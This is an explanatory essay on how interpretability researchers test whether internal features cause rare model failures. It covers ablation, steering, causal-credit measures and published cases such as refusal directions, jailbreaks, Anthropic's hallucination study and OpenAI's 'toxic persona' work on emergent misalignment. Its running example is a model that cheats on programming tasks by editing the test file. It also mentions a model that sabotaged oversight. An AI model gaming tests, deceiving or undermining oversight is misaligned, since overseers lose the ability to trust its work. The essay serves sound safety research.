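An experiment can be too small to show that ablating a feature reduces a rare failure, so finding no reduction doesn't rule out that the feature contributes to it. If an ablation halves a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, a researcher needs about 47,000 runs with the ablation and as many without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

Even with enough runs, the rest of the model may compensate for an ablated part, which interpretability researchers call self-repair. They first noticed it in GPT-2 small, on the name-completion task that Moghadasi and Ghaderi later used in their audit. Three attention heads (units that move information between tokens) copy the right name to the output, but when researchers ablate all three, later heads make up for part of the loss. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of this repair to two heads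 that normally make the copied name less likely.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found the same pattern in a 7-billion-parameter model recalling facts. When they removed the output of one layer's attention heads, the heads in a later layer contributed more than before. For most layers and prompts, removing a layer reduced support for the right answer by less than the layer itself had contributed. One would expect the reduction to be at least as large as that contribution, since other layers may depend on the removed layer.

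*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) measured how much later parts of a model compensate when a single attention head is removed on ordinary text. Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the score of the correct next token, but removing the head lowers that score by only 0.2. Later parts of the model have made up the other 0.3, and a researcher who judged the head by ablation alone would think it less than half as important as it is. In the experiments, the compensation was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the loss, and the model predicted better without the head.

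Part of the repair, possibly 30%, happens because the model divides the activation by a measure of its overall size before computing its output. Removing a component usually makes the activation smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and what remains becomes slightly larger. Removing an SAE feature should have the same effect. But Rushing and Nanda, and McGrath and colleagues, removed heads and layers and looked at the next token, so it is uncertain how much self-repair hides a feature's effect on a failure that spans many tokens, such as cheating.

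An ablation can also be in the wrong place or cover too little of the model. When Che and Li set their refusal direction to zero at one layer and one token, refusals fell by 5 percentage points. Refusals fell by 45 points when they removed it at every layer and every token. The two experiments used the same direction and the same 100 prompts, and differed only in where the direction was ablated.

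This may also explain an apparent conflict between two results on the "unknown entity" feature. Che and Li's removal eliminated only 0.07 of the natural contrast. But when Ferrando and colleagues altered the model's weights so that no layer could write along the feature's direction, abstention dropped sharply. This more thorough removal is better evidence that the direction matters somewhere in the model. It is weaker evidence that the feature's value at the name is what matters, because it changes the model at every token, including many where the feature would have been inactive.

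Moghadasi and Ghaderi's ablation of the "keys" feature had the same limitation. After a null result like theirs, a researcher should remove related features together and repeat the test at earlier layers. If the failure rate still doesn't change, the feature is a much less likely cause. Rescue can also help, because restoring one of several redundant parts may bring the behaviour back even though removing that part alone did nothing.

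### Why a successful ablation doesn't show that the model uses the feature

Suppose ablating a feature makes a model stop cheating on programming tests. The feature may have caused the cheating, but the simplest alternative explanation is that the ablation damaged the model's general abilities. Cheating takes some skill, because the model has to notice a weakness in the tests and write code that exploits it. An ablation that makes the model worse at programming could therefore stop the cheating without removing the reason for it. More elaborate failures are easier to prevent by accident in this way, because they require more skill.

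Steering can also cause a failure by disrupting the model's computation. If a steered model produces harmful output, the added vector may have pushed the activation so far from those that occurred in training that later layers respond arbitrarily. The experiment shows that the model can fail in this way, which may be worth knowing, but it doesn't show that the model fails for the same reason in ordinary use.

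An intervention may also mislead by activating a normally dormant pathway. In 2024, Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues described one form of this, an illusion that can arise in subspace patching (copying only the part of an activation that lies along a chosen direction). It can occur even when the copied value comes from a natural run.

Suppose an activation has two entries, *a* and *b*. Entry *a* is 1 if the tests are impossible to pass and −1 if they aren't, but no later layer uses it. Entry *b* is 0 on every ordinary input, but setting it to 1 would make the model cheat. So the activation is (1, 0) for impossible tests and (−1, 0) for passable ones, and neither entry determines whether the model cheats on these inputs.

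Now suppose that a researcher studies the direction (1, 1). Activations extend further along it when the tests are impossible, so it works as a probe. The part of (1, 0) that lies along this direction is (0.5, 0.5), and the part of (−1, 0) is (−0.5, −0.5). Replacing the second part with the first in a run with ordinary tests gives

(−1, 0) − (−0.5, −0.5) + (0.5, 0.5) = (0, 1).

Entry *b* is now 1 and the model cheats. The direction predicts impossible tests and controls cheating, and setting it to a naturally occurring value is enough to make the model cheat. Yet the model never uses this direction in ordinary runs. The experiment produced cheating by turning a difference in *a* into a difference in *b*, the only one of the two entries that affects cheating.

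Makelov and colleagues found this illusion inside the layers' internal computations. They argue that it is less likely in the activations that one layer passes to the next, which is where Che and Li made their changes. But Che and Li acknowledge that even when a feature has a natural value, the whole activation can be one that no prompt would produce. A high score in their tests is therefore strong evidence, but not proof, that the model uses a feature.

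Finally, even if the model uses a feature, that feature may be only one of several routes to the failure. In *SAE Interventions are Unreliable*, Cui, Shen and Yang (2026) found that, in the settings they tested, a behaviour stopped by suppressing SAE features could often return while those features stayed suppressed. So a developer who has stopped a failure by suppressing a feature shouldn't assume that the model can no longer fail in this way.

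### Controls for steering and ablation

The most basic control is to repeat the experiment with random directions. Sofroniew and colleagues reported that steering with a "desperate" vector makes a model cheat more often. The control for that result is to measure how often the model cheats when steered with a random vector of the same length. Ferrando and colleagues ran this kind of control with ten random SAE features, at the same layer and strength as the feature they were testing.

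An ablation control has to match more than the number of features removed. Most SAE features are zero on any given token, so removing 16 at random removes almost nothing. Tiwari and colleagues report that their random ablations hardly changed the model's output, which makes the 1% of flipped answers a very weak baseline. Their comparison with the features best aligned with the probe is more convincing. Removing those features took away 13.9% of the activation's length, compared with 5.7% for the shared features, yet it flipped half as many answers. The size of the change therefore can't explain why removing the shared features flipped more answers.

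Che and Li matched their random sets to the agreement features in number and in how often they were active. The random sets moved the verb preference by 0.28 to 0.65, compared with a natural contrast of 7.32. The agreement features changed the activation only about twice as much as the random sets did, so the size of that change can't explain their much larger effect either.

Researchers should also check that the model still works after an ablation. Tiwari and colleagues counted an output as coherent if it was "True" or "False", and every output met this standard, but a model that no longer understood the statements could meet it too. The ablation shifted the probabilities of the model's possible next words only slightly, which is better evidence that the model still worked. For a failure on programming tasks, researchers can check whether the model still solves the tasks that it solved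 honestly before. If an ablation reduces cheating from 30% to 10% and honest solutions from 60% to 20%, it has probably just made the model worse at programming.

Steering in both directions helps to separate a specific effect from damage. If a feature promotes cheating, adding its direction should make cheating more common and subtracting it should make cheating less common. Damage will often push the rate the same way in both cases. The two effects can be estimated as

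directional effect = (rate after adding − rate after subtracting) ÷ 2

common effect = (rate after adding + rate after subtracting) ÷ 2 − rate without steering.

Suppose a model cheats in 30% of runs, and that this falls to 18% when a researcher subtracts the feature's direction and to 20% when they add it. A researcher who only tried subtraction would report that the feature accounts for 12 of the 30 points. But the directional effect (half the difference between the two results) is only 1 point, while the common effect (the average change from the baseline) is −11 points. Nearly all of the reduction would therefore have happened whether the researcher added or subtracted the direction.

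This check works poorly when the failure is very rare. If a model fails in 1 of every 1,000 runs, researchers need a very large number of runs to detect whether subtracting the direction lowers that rate. Adding the direction may visibly raise the rate, but that shows only that the direction can produce the failure. To test subtraction, researchers need prompts on which the model fails more often, or a starting point partway through a failing run.

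Testing an intervention at several strengths is also important. When Tiwari and colleagues removed increasing numbers of shared features, the share of flipped answers rose to 31% with 96 features and then fell to 10% with 126, because the last features removed had pushed the answers the other way. Removing only the full set would have shown less than a third of the largest effect. In Che and Li's experiment, an extreme value had a clear effect, but a natural value did almost nothing.

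At least one of the strengths should therefore lie within the feature's natural range, and researchers should report what value the feature reached. For a rare failure, this range has to include values from the failing runs. A feature that causes 1 failure in 1,000 runs might do so only at values it reaches once in 1,000 runs, far above the 95th percentile that Che and Li used. Setting it to the 95th percentile would then have no effect, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that the feature is harmless at natural values. Copying the value from a failing run avoids this mistake.

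## How is credit divided when a failure has many causes?

Even if a model uses a feature in producing a failure, other features may have been just as necessary. A researcher who studied any one of them could report it as the explanation.

### Three conditions and one failure

Suppose a model cheats on a programming task if and only if its code keeps failing the tests (A), it is running out of tokens (B) and it can edit the test file (C). Each condition holds in 10% of runs, independently of the others. Each has one feature that is active exactly when the condition holds, and the model relies on all three features. The base rate of cheating is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000.

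| Features active | Runs | Failures among them | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100,000 | 1,000 | 1% |
| A and B | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10% |
| A, B and C | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100% |

Feature A is active in all 1,000 failures and in 99,000 of the 999,000 successes. Its recall is 100%, its false-alarm rate is 9.9% and its AUROC is about 0.95, but only 1% of the runs it flags are failures. The same is true of B and C.

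Ablating any one of the three features prevents every failure. If three teams each study a different feature, each can truthfully report that its feature accounts for 100% of the failures, even though the three shares add up to 300%.

Now suppose the model has two features for running out of tokens, B₁ and B₂, which are always active together. The model cheats when A, C and at least one of these two are active. If a researcher ablates only B₁, the model still fails 1,000 times because B₂ is still active. Ablating only B₂ has no effect either, but ablating both stops every failure. Someone who tested features one at a time would conclude that running out of tokens has nothing to do with the cheating.

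Philosophers, epidemiologists and computer scientists have proposed several ways to describe or divide causal credit when a failure has many causes. These methods do not fully agree, mostly because they are meant for different questions.

### Mackie's INUS conditions

In *Causes and Conditions* (1965), the philosopher J. L. Mackie asks what experts mean when they say that a short circuit caused a house fire. The short circuit wasn't necessary for a fire, since an overturned oil stove could also have started one. It wasn't sufficient either, because the fire also needed flammable material nearby and no well-placed sprinkler. Mackie answers that the short circuit was "an insufficient but necessary part of a condition which is itself unnecessary but sufficient". He calls this an INUS condition, after the initials of the four adjectives.

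More formally, A is an INUS condition of a result if the result occurs exactly when

(A and X) or Y

holds, where X stands for whatever else A needs and Y for all the other ways the result can come about, and neither A nor X is sufficient alone. In the example, X is B and C together. There is no Y, so A is actually necessary for cheating, and Mackie would call it "at least" an INUS condition. If the model also cheated whenever a user told it to, there would be a second route and A would be an ordinary INUS condition. One can say all this without knowing what X and Y are, which is the usual position of a researcher who has found one relevant feature.

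To say that A caused a particular failure is to claim more. A and X must both have been present on that occasion, and no complete set of conditions without A can have been present. B₁ fails the second requirement because A, B₂ and C were enough by themselves. Mackie compares such cases to a man shot by a firing squad when two bullets go through his heart at once. Neither bullet meets his conditions for being the cause, though "one bullet or the other" does. He thinks our ordinary concept of a cause doesn't settle such cases and that we are free to adopt a rule. So a report that names the pair is right, but a report that B₁ caused the failure is neither clearly right nor clearly wrong.

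Another of his cases looks the same under ablation but has a different answer. Smith and Jones commit a crime, and if they hadn't, the head of their organisation would have sent others to do it. Smith and Jones still caused the crime, because the others never acted. Self-repair in language models is similar, since later parts of the model compensate only when an earlier part is missing. When an ablation has no effect, a researcher can tell the two cases apart by checking the original run. If the second feature was already contributing to the failure in that run, the case is like the two bullets. If it began contributing only after the ablation, the first feature caused the failure.

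### Component causes and attributable fractions

Epidemiologists have a similar model, which they usually draw as a pie. Rothman and Greenland (2005), in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, define a sufficient cause as a minimal set of conditions that inevitably produces a disease, and each member of the set as a component cause. A disease can have several sufficient causes, and they can share components. Removing one component prevents every sufficient cause that contains it from being completed, so a component can be worth removing even if it is neither necessary nor sufficient for the disease.

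Unlike Mackie, epidemiologists also attach numbers to causes. The attributable fraction is the share of cases that would not have occurred without the cause:

attributable fraction = (failure rate − failure rate without the cause) ÷ failure rate.

For A, this is (0.001 − 0) ÷ 0.001, or 100%. For B₁, it is zero.

In a hypothetical example from Rothman and Greenland, the rate of head and neck cancer per 100,000 person-years is 12 among people who smoke and drink, 3 among those who only drink, and 4 among those who only smoke. If these differences are causal, smoking accounts for 9 of the 12 cases (75%) and alcohol for 8 (67%). The fractions add up to 142% because some cases needed both. Pearce and Greenland (2022), in *On the evolution of concepts*, count the overlap separately in a hypothetical group exposed to tobacco smoke and asbestos. Of 35 cases, 21 needed both exposures and 9 needed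 only smoking, so removing smoking would prevent 30. Removing asbestos would prevent 25, including the same 21.

The sum of such fractions has no upper limit, but people have mistakenly treated them as parts of a single total. In the 1970s, scientists at the US National Institutes of Health proposed that occupational exposures might account for as much as 40% of cancer. Some critics replied that much less than 40% was left after subtracting the shares due to smoking, diet, alcohol and so on. Rothman and Greenland call this reply fallacious, whatever the merits of the 40% estimate, because the fractions can add up to more than 100%. Likewise, if one team shows that a "desperate" feature accounts for 90% of a model's cheating, that is no reason to doubt another team's claim that a different feature accounts for 60%.

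A cause appears stronger when the other conditions it needs are more common. In the example, A raises the failure rate from zero to 1%. If a product update made the test file editable in every run, A would raise it to 10%, even though nothing inside the model had changed.

This matters for benchmarks built to provoke a failure. Suppose the token limit is always tight and the test file is always editable on such a benchmark. A then has a precision of 100%, and activating it always makes the model cheat. B and C seem irrelevant because they never vary. In ordinary use, the same model would cheat in only 1% of the runs in which A was active. Rothman and Greenland describe the same problem with heritability, a measure of how far genes account for differences in a population. Genes that a disease requires don't count towards its heritability if everybody carries them.

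The attributable fraction is the share of failures that removing a feature would have prevented, so it may be smaller than the share in which the feature took part. B₁ was active and able to contribute in all 1,000 failures, but removing it would have prevented none.

### Probabilities of necessity and sufficiency

Judea Pearl, the author of the causal hierarchy, defined two probabilities for individual cases. The probability of necessity (PN) applies to runs that failed with the feature active, and the probability of sufficiency (PS) to runs that succeeded with it inactive:

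PN = P(the run would have succeeded with the feature inactive | feature active, run failed)

PS = P(the run would have failed with the feature active | feature inactive, run succeeded).

In the three-condition example, PN is 1 for A because no failure would have happened without it. PS is only 0.01 because activating A in a successful run that lacked it leads to cheating only if B and C both hold.

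Usually nobody knows how the same run would have gone both ways, so these probabilities have to be estimated from failure rates, and that takes assumptions. One is that there is no confounding, meaning that nothing else which affects failure is more common in the runs with the feature than in those without it. Another is monotonicity, meaning that activating the feature never prevents a failure that would otherwise have occurred. If both hold, and the failure rate is q₁ with the feature active and q₀ with it inactive, then

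PN = (q₁ − q₀) ÷ q₁

PS = (q₁ − q₀) ÷ (1 − q₀).

For a feature that raises the failure rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 50, PN is 0.019 ÷ 0.02, or 0.95, and PS is 0.019 ÷ 0.999, or about 0.019. So 95% of the failures with the feature active would not have happened without it, but activating it in the successful runs where it was inactive would make fewer than 2% of them fail. Much of the dispute about paresis can be described in the same terms. Syphilis has a PN of 1 and a low PS for paresis. Scriven thought necessity was enough for an explanation, while Hempel wanted something close to sufficiency.

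Internal features often violate the assumption of no confounding. A model computes its features from the same prompt, so whatever activates one feature usually activates others and may affect the outcome by a separate path. In the earlier table of 11,000 runs, impossible tests activated the feature and also led to the failures. The formula gives a PN of 0.95 for that feature, but the true value is zero. The formula also gives B₁ a PN of 1, because the model fails in 1% of runs with B₁ active and in none without it. The true value is again zero, because B₂ is active whenever B₁ is.

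An experiment can replace this assumption. If monotonicity holds and the researcher can remove the feature cleanly from every run, then

PN = (failures with nothing changed − failures with the feature removed) ÷ failures with the feature active.

The 11,000 runs included 30 failures, 20 of them with the feature active. If removing the feature leaves all 30 failures, PN is zero. If it leaves 11, PN is 19 ÷ 20, or 0.95.

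Monotonicity is harder to check, and there is little reason to expect it of a feature that feeds into many later computations. In the earlier example, ablation lowers cheating from 30 runs in 100 to 20. If the feature was active in all 30 cheating runs, PN is one third with monotonicity. Without monotonicity, PN could be anything from one third to 1, and the formula then gives only a lower limit.

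### Degree of responsibility

PN gives a redundant cause no credit at all, which seems too harsh. If eleven people vote for a candidate and nobody votes against, no single vote made a difference, but the votes together certainly did. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, use this example to argue that responsibility comes in degrees, and that each voter is less responsible for an 11–0 victory than for a 6–5 one. Their measure is

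degree of responsibility = 1 ÷ (k + 1),

where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the result depended on this one. After a 6–5 vote, k is zero for each of the six winning voters, so each has a responsibility of 1. After an 11–0 vote, five others would have to switch sides before one more switch could change the result, so each voter has a responsibility of 1/6.

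In the three-condition example, A, B and C each have responsibility 1. B₁ has responsibility 1/2, because the failure would depend on it if B₂ were removed first. If ten features were interchangeable, each would have responsibility 1/10. A low but non-zero value therefore suggests that the feature belongs to a group and removing the whole group might stop the failure.

The degrees don't add up to a fixed total. They sum to 6 for the six voters on the winning side of the 6–5 vote, but to less than 2 for the eleven on the winning side of the other vote. The measure also treats all changes equally, so a tiny adjustment to one feature counts as much as switching off another.

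Finding k requires knowing which other features could have done the same job. When someone doesn't know the full situation, Chockler and Halpern use a degree of blame, which is the expected degree of responsibility given what that person knows. The calculation also applies to features, though the word "blame" suits voters better. A researcher who thinks B₁ is equally likely to have one duplicate or none would assign it a degree of blame of 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1, or 0.75.

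### Shapley values and the choice of baseline

Unlike these measures, Shapley values divide a failure into shares that add up to 100%. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced them in 1953 to divide a group's winnings among its members. To apply them to a failure, one starts from a baseline run, switches the features to their values in the failing run one at a time, and records how much each switch raises the probability of failure. A feature's Shapley value is this increase averaged over all possible orders.

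Three conditions can be added in six orders. If none holds in the baseline, the failure appears only when the last one is added. Each condition comes last in two of the six, so each gets one third of the credit.

Replacing B with B₁ and B₂ gives 24 possible orders. B₁ makes the difference only if it comes after both A and C but before B₂, which happens in 2 of the 24, so it gets 1/12 of the credit. B₂ also gets 1/12, while A and C get 5/12 each. The token shortage got a third of the credit when one feature carried it, but the pair gets only a sixth. If the failure had required both features instead of either one, all four conditions would get a quarter each, giving the pair half. So the credit for a condition depends on how many features carry it and how they combine, even when the model behaves identically on every prompt.

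The baseline matters even more. Suppose an engineer compares the failing run with a successful one in which the tests were also failing and tokens were also running out. The runs differ only in whether the model could edit the test file, so C gets all the credit and A and B get none. The engineer could instead use a typical run as the baseline, drawing each missing value at random from ordinary use. If A held in half of all runs and B and C each held in a tenth, A would get about 0.19 and B and C about 0.41 each. The remaining 0.005 is the probability that a typical run fails.

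All three calculations are correct, but they make different comparisons. The comparison with the matched run explains why this run failed and that one didn't. The comparison with a typical run gives more credit to unusual conditions, which is often what people want from an explanation. A Shapley value is therefore hard to interpret without a stated baseline.

### The same case under each measure

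The table applies each measure to the example, first with B as one feature and then with B₁ and B₂. The Shapley values use a baseline in which no condition holds.

| Measure | Question | A, B or C, no duplicate | A or C, with B₁ and B₂ | B₁ or B₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mackie's test | Was it an essential part of every complete set of conditions present? | yes | yes | no |
| Attributable fraction | What share of failures would removing it prevent? | 100% | 100% | 0% |
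| PN | Would this failing run have succeeded without it? | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| PS | Would adding it make a successful run fail? | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Responsibility | How close was the failure to depending on it? | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Shapley value | What is its share if the shares must add up to 100%? | 1/3 | 5/12 | 1/12 |

For a developer who plans to change one feature, the relevant figure is the attributable fraction, which correctly shows no benefit from changing B₁ alone. Responsibility is more useful to someone still looking for causes, because it counts B₁ and B₂ as causes too. Shapley values are easy to misread here. Removing A would prevent all of the failures, but its value of one third could be taken to mean that removing it would prevent only a third of them.

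### Refusal and misalignment in real models

Researchers first attributed refusal to a single direction and later found several. Andy Arditi and colleagues reported in 2024 that removing one direction from the activations of 13 open chat models largely stopped them from refusing harmful requests. In 2025, Tom Wollschläger and colleagues used a gradient-based search to find several directions that control refusal, including cones (sets of directions in which any positive mixture also belongs to the set). Both results can be right, because if a behaviour depends on several things at once, removing any one of them may be enough to stop it. Wollschläger and colleagues also showed that two directions at right angles can still affect each other under intervention, so we can't count separate causes by counting directions.

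Explaining a single case also tends to take more than one feature. Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, needed about six internal changes on average to explain an individual jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to answer a request it would normally refuse).

Some features contribute to a failure by becoming less active. The "misaligned persona" feature, which OpenAI linked to GPT-4o's general misbehaviour after training on bad advice, came from a search for the SAE features whose activity had risen most. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (December 2025) instead examines the 1,000 features, in a dictionary of two million, whose activity had fallen most. The researchers steered the misaligned models with each one and found several that restored good behaviour.

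Steering with the feature that had fallen most worked best. It brought the misalignment score below 1% in every misaligned model while the rate of incoherent answers stayed below 1%, whereas steering with any of the other effective features increased incoherence. OpenAI calls this the "assistant persona" feature because it is active on instructional, explanatory text and most strongly on the marker that opens each of the assistant's messages. Many of the other nine strongest features relate to answering questions or giving advice, but two are labeled "sad news" and "quotes in official announcements", which don't suggest safeguards.

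Steering the original model away from many of the assistant features had only a limited effect on misbehaviour, while steering with the misaligned persona features could increase or reduce it. OpenAI concludes that the persona features drive misalignment and the assistant features protect against it. In Mackie's terms, the loss of a protective feature is a negative condition, like a missing sprinkler. Removing a sprinkler doesn't start a fire, so we would expect steering away from the assistant features to have a limited effect.

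However, a feature that can stop a failure need not have helped to cause it by becoming less active. Suppose a model misbehaves whenever the value of a persona feature minus the value of an assistant feature is above 0.5. Before training on bad advice, the persona feature is at 0 and the assistant feature is at 1. Afterwards, they are at 2 and 0. Steering the assistant feature up to 2 stops the misbehaviour, since 2 − 2 = 0, but restoring it to its original value of 1 does not, since 2 − 1 = 1. In this hypothetical model, the drop in the assistant feature made no difference by itself. OpenAI steered at every token with a fixed strength, 0.4 times the typical length of an activation. To find out how much of the misalignment is due to the drop, researchers would have to restore the feature only to its value before the training. The steering result is still valid for choosing a remedy, and OpenAI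 suggests either suppressing the persona features or restoring the assistant ones.

### What a neuron means and what it does in combination

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in an essay that neural networks are much easier to interpret than most researchers had thought. One neuron in a well-known image model responds to both animals' faces and the fronts of cars, and researchers had often cited it as evidence that networks mix unrelated concepts. Cammarata thinks it detects pointed shapes. The Hindustan Times reports that he now estimates that about 70% of the neurons in a random sample of 500 from the older language model GPT-2 XL have one main meaning. In 2023 he could interpret only 1.7% of that model's neurons.

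Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. He thinks the essay is too generous about what counts as a single meaning. He also objects, in the Hindustan Times paraphrase, that a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks.

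The example is deliberately absurd, but the three-condition model shows its point is sound. Someone could label A, B and C perfectly, as "failing tests", "few tokens left" and "editable test file", and still not know that the model cheats when all three are active. No one can check every combination either, because GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons form about 47 billion pairs and nearly 5 quadrillion triples.

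Cammarata might accept much of this. In passages that the blogger thezvi quotes in *I Can See Everything*, he proposes studying a network's mechanisms and the data that flows between them. He expects a concept like deception to have a finer structure that researchers can find only by looking, and he argues that each neuron they understand narrows down what its neighbours could be doing. If that is right, researchers could follow the connections from A, B and C to the point where they meet, without testing trillions of triples. But the connections would then explain the failure, and a list of neurons with their meanings doesn't include them. It is uncertain how well this would work in much larger models, for a combination that occurs once in 1,000 runs.

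### When one cause is enough

People constantly name single causes, and they are often right to. We say that turning the switch made the light come on, though the light also needed power, sound wiring and a working bulb. Rothman and Greenland explain that we credit the switch because it is usually the last condition to be met and the only one anybody has to change.

Mackie makes a similar idea precise with what he calls a causal field, the range of cases within which one looks for a difference. It serves much the same purpose as a contrast class. Exposure to radiation may explain why a man developed skin cancer now and not earlier in his life, but not why he developed it when other exposed men did not.

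A trait can have different causes in different settings without any disagreement about the facts. Chickens with certain genes develop yellow shanks if they eat yellow corn. A farmer who feeds yellow corn to several strains sees yellow shanks in only one of them and calls the trait genetic. Another farmer, who keeps only the susceptible strain and feeds some birds yellow corn and others white, blames the diet. Similarly, a team whose tasks always have tight token limits might blame a model's cheating on editable test files, while a team whose test files are always editable might blame the token limits. Both teams are right about their own tasks, but neither explanation generalises to the other team's tasks.

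It is reasonable to name one condition as the cause if it is the one that changed. Suppose the model ran short of tokens in 1% of runs before an update and 10% after it, and cheating rose from 1 run in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. The token shortage explains the increase, even though failing tests and editable files are still necessary for every failure. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, builds something like this into his definition of causation by taking into account which conditions are normal. People tend to pick the abnormal condition as the cause.

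An investigator can also reasonably name the cause that someone can fix. A change of diet, for example, can prevent the intellectual disability that the inherited disease phenylketonuria may cause. A developer can't ensure that a model's code always passes its tests, but can easily make the test file read-only, which in the example stops all the cheating. Calling the editable file "the cause" is then a practical recommendation, not evidence that the file contributed more than the failing tests did. Making the file read-only also won't stop the model from cheating in ways that don't involve editing it, such as copying the expected answers into its code.

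A high rank in a search is a poor reason to single out a feature. A, B and C predict the failures equally well, so chance would decide which came first, as it did among the top features in the GPT-2 "keys" audit. A researcher who picked the top feature would have found a real cause and could show by ablation that it accounts for every failure, but the explanation would still leave out the other two.

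## Which published cases credit one feature, and what did they show?

Between October 2024 and May 2026, researchers at Transluce, OpenAI and Anthropic published cases in which they attributed a model's failure to one feature or a small group of features. In most of these cases, changing the feature changed the behaviour. The researchers much more rarely tested whether the feature could pick out the failing runs, or whether its natural values were enough to produce the failure.

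### Bible verses and 9.11

In 2024, many language models answered that 9.11 is larger than 9.8. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, investigated why Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, made this mistake. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) had trained a language model to write a short description of each of the model's neurons (*Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*), so Transluce could search the neurons by meaning.

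Some of the neurons active on the question had descriptions about Bible verses. In a Bible, verse 9:8 comes before verse 9:11, so these neurons might push the model towards treating 9.11 as larger than 9.8. When Transluce removed them, accuracy rose by 21 percentage points. The model must have been wrong at least 21% of the time before that, so this failure was not rare.

An ablation that improves a model's answers is usually more convincing than one that only stops a behaviour, because removing part of a model seldom makes it better at arithmetic. These comparisons have only two possible answers, though, so an ablation that reduces the model to guessing could raise its accuracy from 20% to 50%. Ruling this out requires checking that the model still correctly answers the comparisons it got right before.

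Even if the effect is specific, it can't be credited to one feature, because the Bible neurons were a group and Transluce also implicated several other clusters. The "Bible" label may also be too narrow. Dates, software versions and numbered headings follow the same order as Bible verses, so the neurons could respond to numbered sequences in general, with the Bible supplying many of the examples.

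### Invented answers in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic published an account of why Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes invents answers. They used attribution graphs, which estimate how strongly the features active on a single prompt influence one another and the output. When a user asks which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model doesn't recognise the name and declines to answer. In the graph, a group of "can't answer" features appeared to be active by default when a user asks something. Features for familiar names and known answers inhibit this group, so the model answers the same question about Michael Jordan.

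On this account, the model can invent an answer when it recognises a name but doesn't know the fact. When the researchers asked it for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it named a famous paper that he didn't write. Several of the "known answer" features were active. When the researchers strongly inhibited them, the "can't answer" features became more active and the model eventually declined to answer. The model had said it couldn't name a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, but activating the "known answer" features made it invent one.

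These experiments show control in both directions. They also explain why the model invented a paper by Karpathy but not one by Batson. However, the "known answer" features were less active on the question about Karpathy, which the model got wrong, than on the one about Jordan, which it got right. An alarm triggered by high activity in these features would therefore flag the correct answer before the wrong one. If the account is right, the failure occurs because the model recognises a name but doesn't know the fact, and no single feature in the account measures that mismatch.

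The researchers also had to use strengths well above the features' values on the original prompts, and activating the "unknown name" features didn't make the model decline the question about Jordan. They concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism. That caution seems right, because a comparable feature in Gemma had little effect when Che and Li set it to a natural value. We also can't tell from a few chosen prompts how often the failure occurs, or how often this mechanism is responsible for it.

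### The "toxic persona" feature

OpenAI found its "misaligned persona" feature through a much larger search. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), the technical paper about it, calls it the "toxic persona" feature. Emergent misalignment is the failure in which a model trained on bad answers in one narrow field starts to give malicious answers elsewhere. For example, a version of GPT-4o trained on wrong advice about car maintenance suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank.

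Wang and colleagues measured the failure with 44 prompts likely to elicit it and a language model that graded the responses. They then searched a dictionary of 2.1 million SAE features in several steps:

1. They measured how much each feature's average value on the 44 prompts had risen after training, averaged over nine misaligned models, and ranked the features by this increase.
2. They took 1,000 features with large increases and steered the original GPT-4o with each.
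3. They kept the ten that produced the most misalignment while leaving no more than 10% of responses incoherent.

The "toxic persona" feature ranked tenth by increase but had the strongest effect under steering. None of the nine features ranked above it were in the final ten. A researcher who credited the top feature after the first step would have chosen one with a weaker effect.

Adding the feature's direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the models trained on bad answers. The limit on incoherence makes it less likely that steering just broke the models. However, the researchers steered at every token and set the strength by how much the model could tolerate. The experiments therefore show that steering the feature can control misalignment, but not that the values the feature reaches without steering are high enough to cause it.

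Wang and colleagues also report that the rise in the feature's activation perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones they examined. This predicts which models are misaligned, but a misaligned model still gives many acceptable answers, and the result doesn't show whether the feature is more active in the runs where the answer is malicious. The researchers had used nine of the misaligned models to rank the features, so some separation was to be expected for those models.

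The result most relevant to rare failures comes from models trained on a mix of good and bad data. With 5% bad data, the feature was already substantially more active, although the models scored 0% on the misalignment test. Misalignment appeared only when the share of bad data reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code. The feature may have given early warning of a failure too rare for the test to catch. If a model gives a malicious answer once in 10,000 responses, a test of 1,000 responses has a 90% chance of finding none. Alternatively, the feature may respond to bad training data even when the model would never misbehave.

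One further case favours the first reading. The feature was more active in a model that had learned to cheat on coding problems. That model scored 0% on the same misalignment test but showed more deception and more sabotage of oversight on other tests.

But "toxic persona" doesn't account for everything the misaligned models do. Steering with it made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts but not give more factually wrong answers, whereas steering with a feature for sarcasm and satire could produce wrong answers. Several of the ten features relate to sarcasm, and no single feature produced the same pattern of misbehaviour as any model trained on bad answers. The general misbehaviour should therefore be attributed to a group of features, even if one of them has the largest effect on the main score.

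The researchers call this a relatively easy case. They already knew about the misbehaviour, a grader could easily recognise it, and they didn't need extensive sampling to reproduce it. They could also compare the model before and after a short period of training. A developer investigating a failure that occurs once in 1,000 runs of a finished product might have none of these advantages.

### Latent attribution

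The ranking used to find "toxic persona" needs a second model for comparison, and it favours features that changed over those that affect the failure. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) describes an OpenAI method that avoids both problems by using a single model and estimating each feature's effect on the failure.

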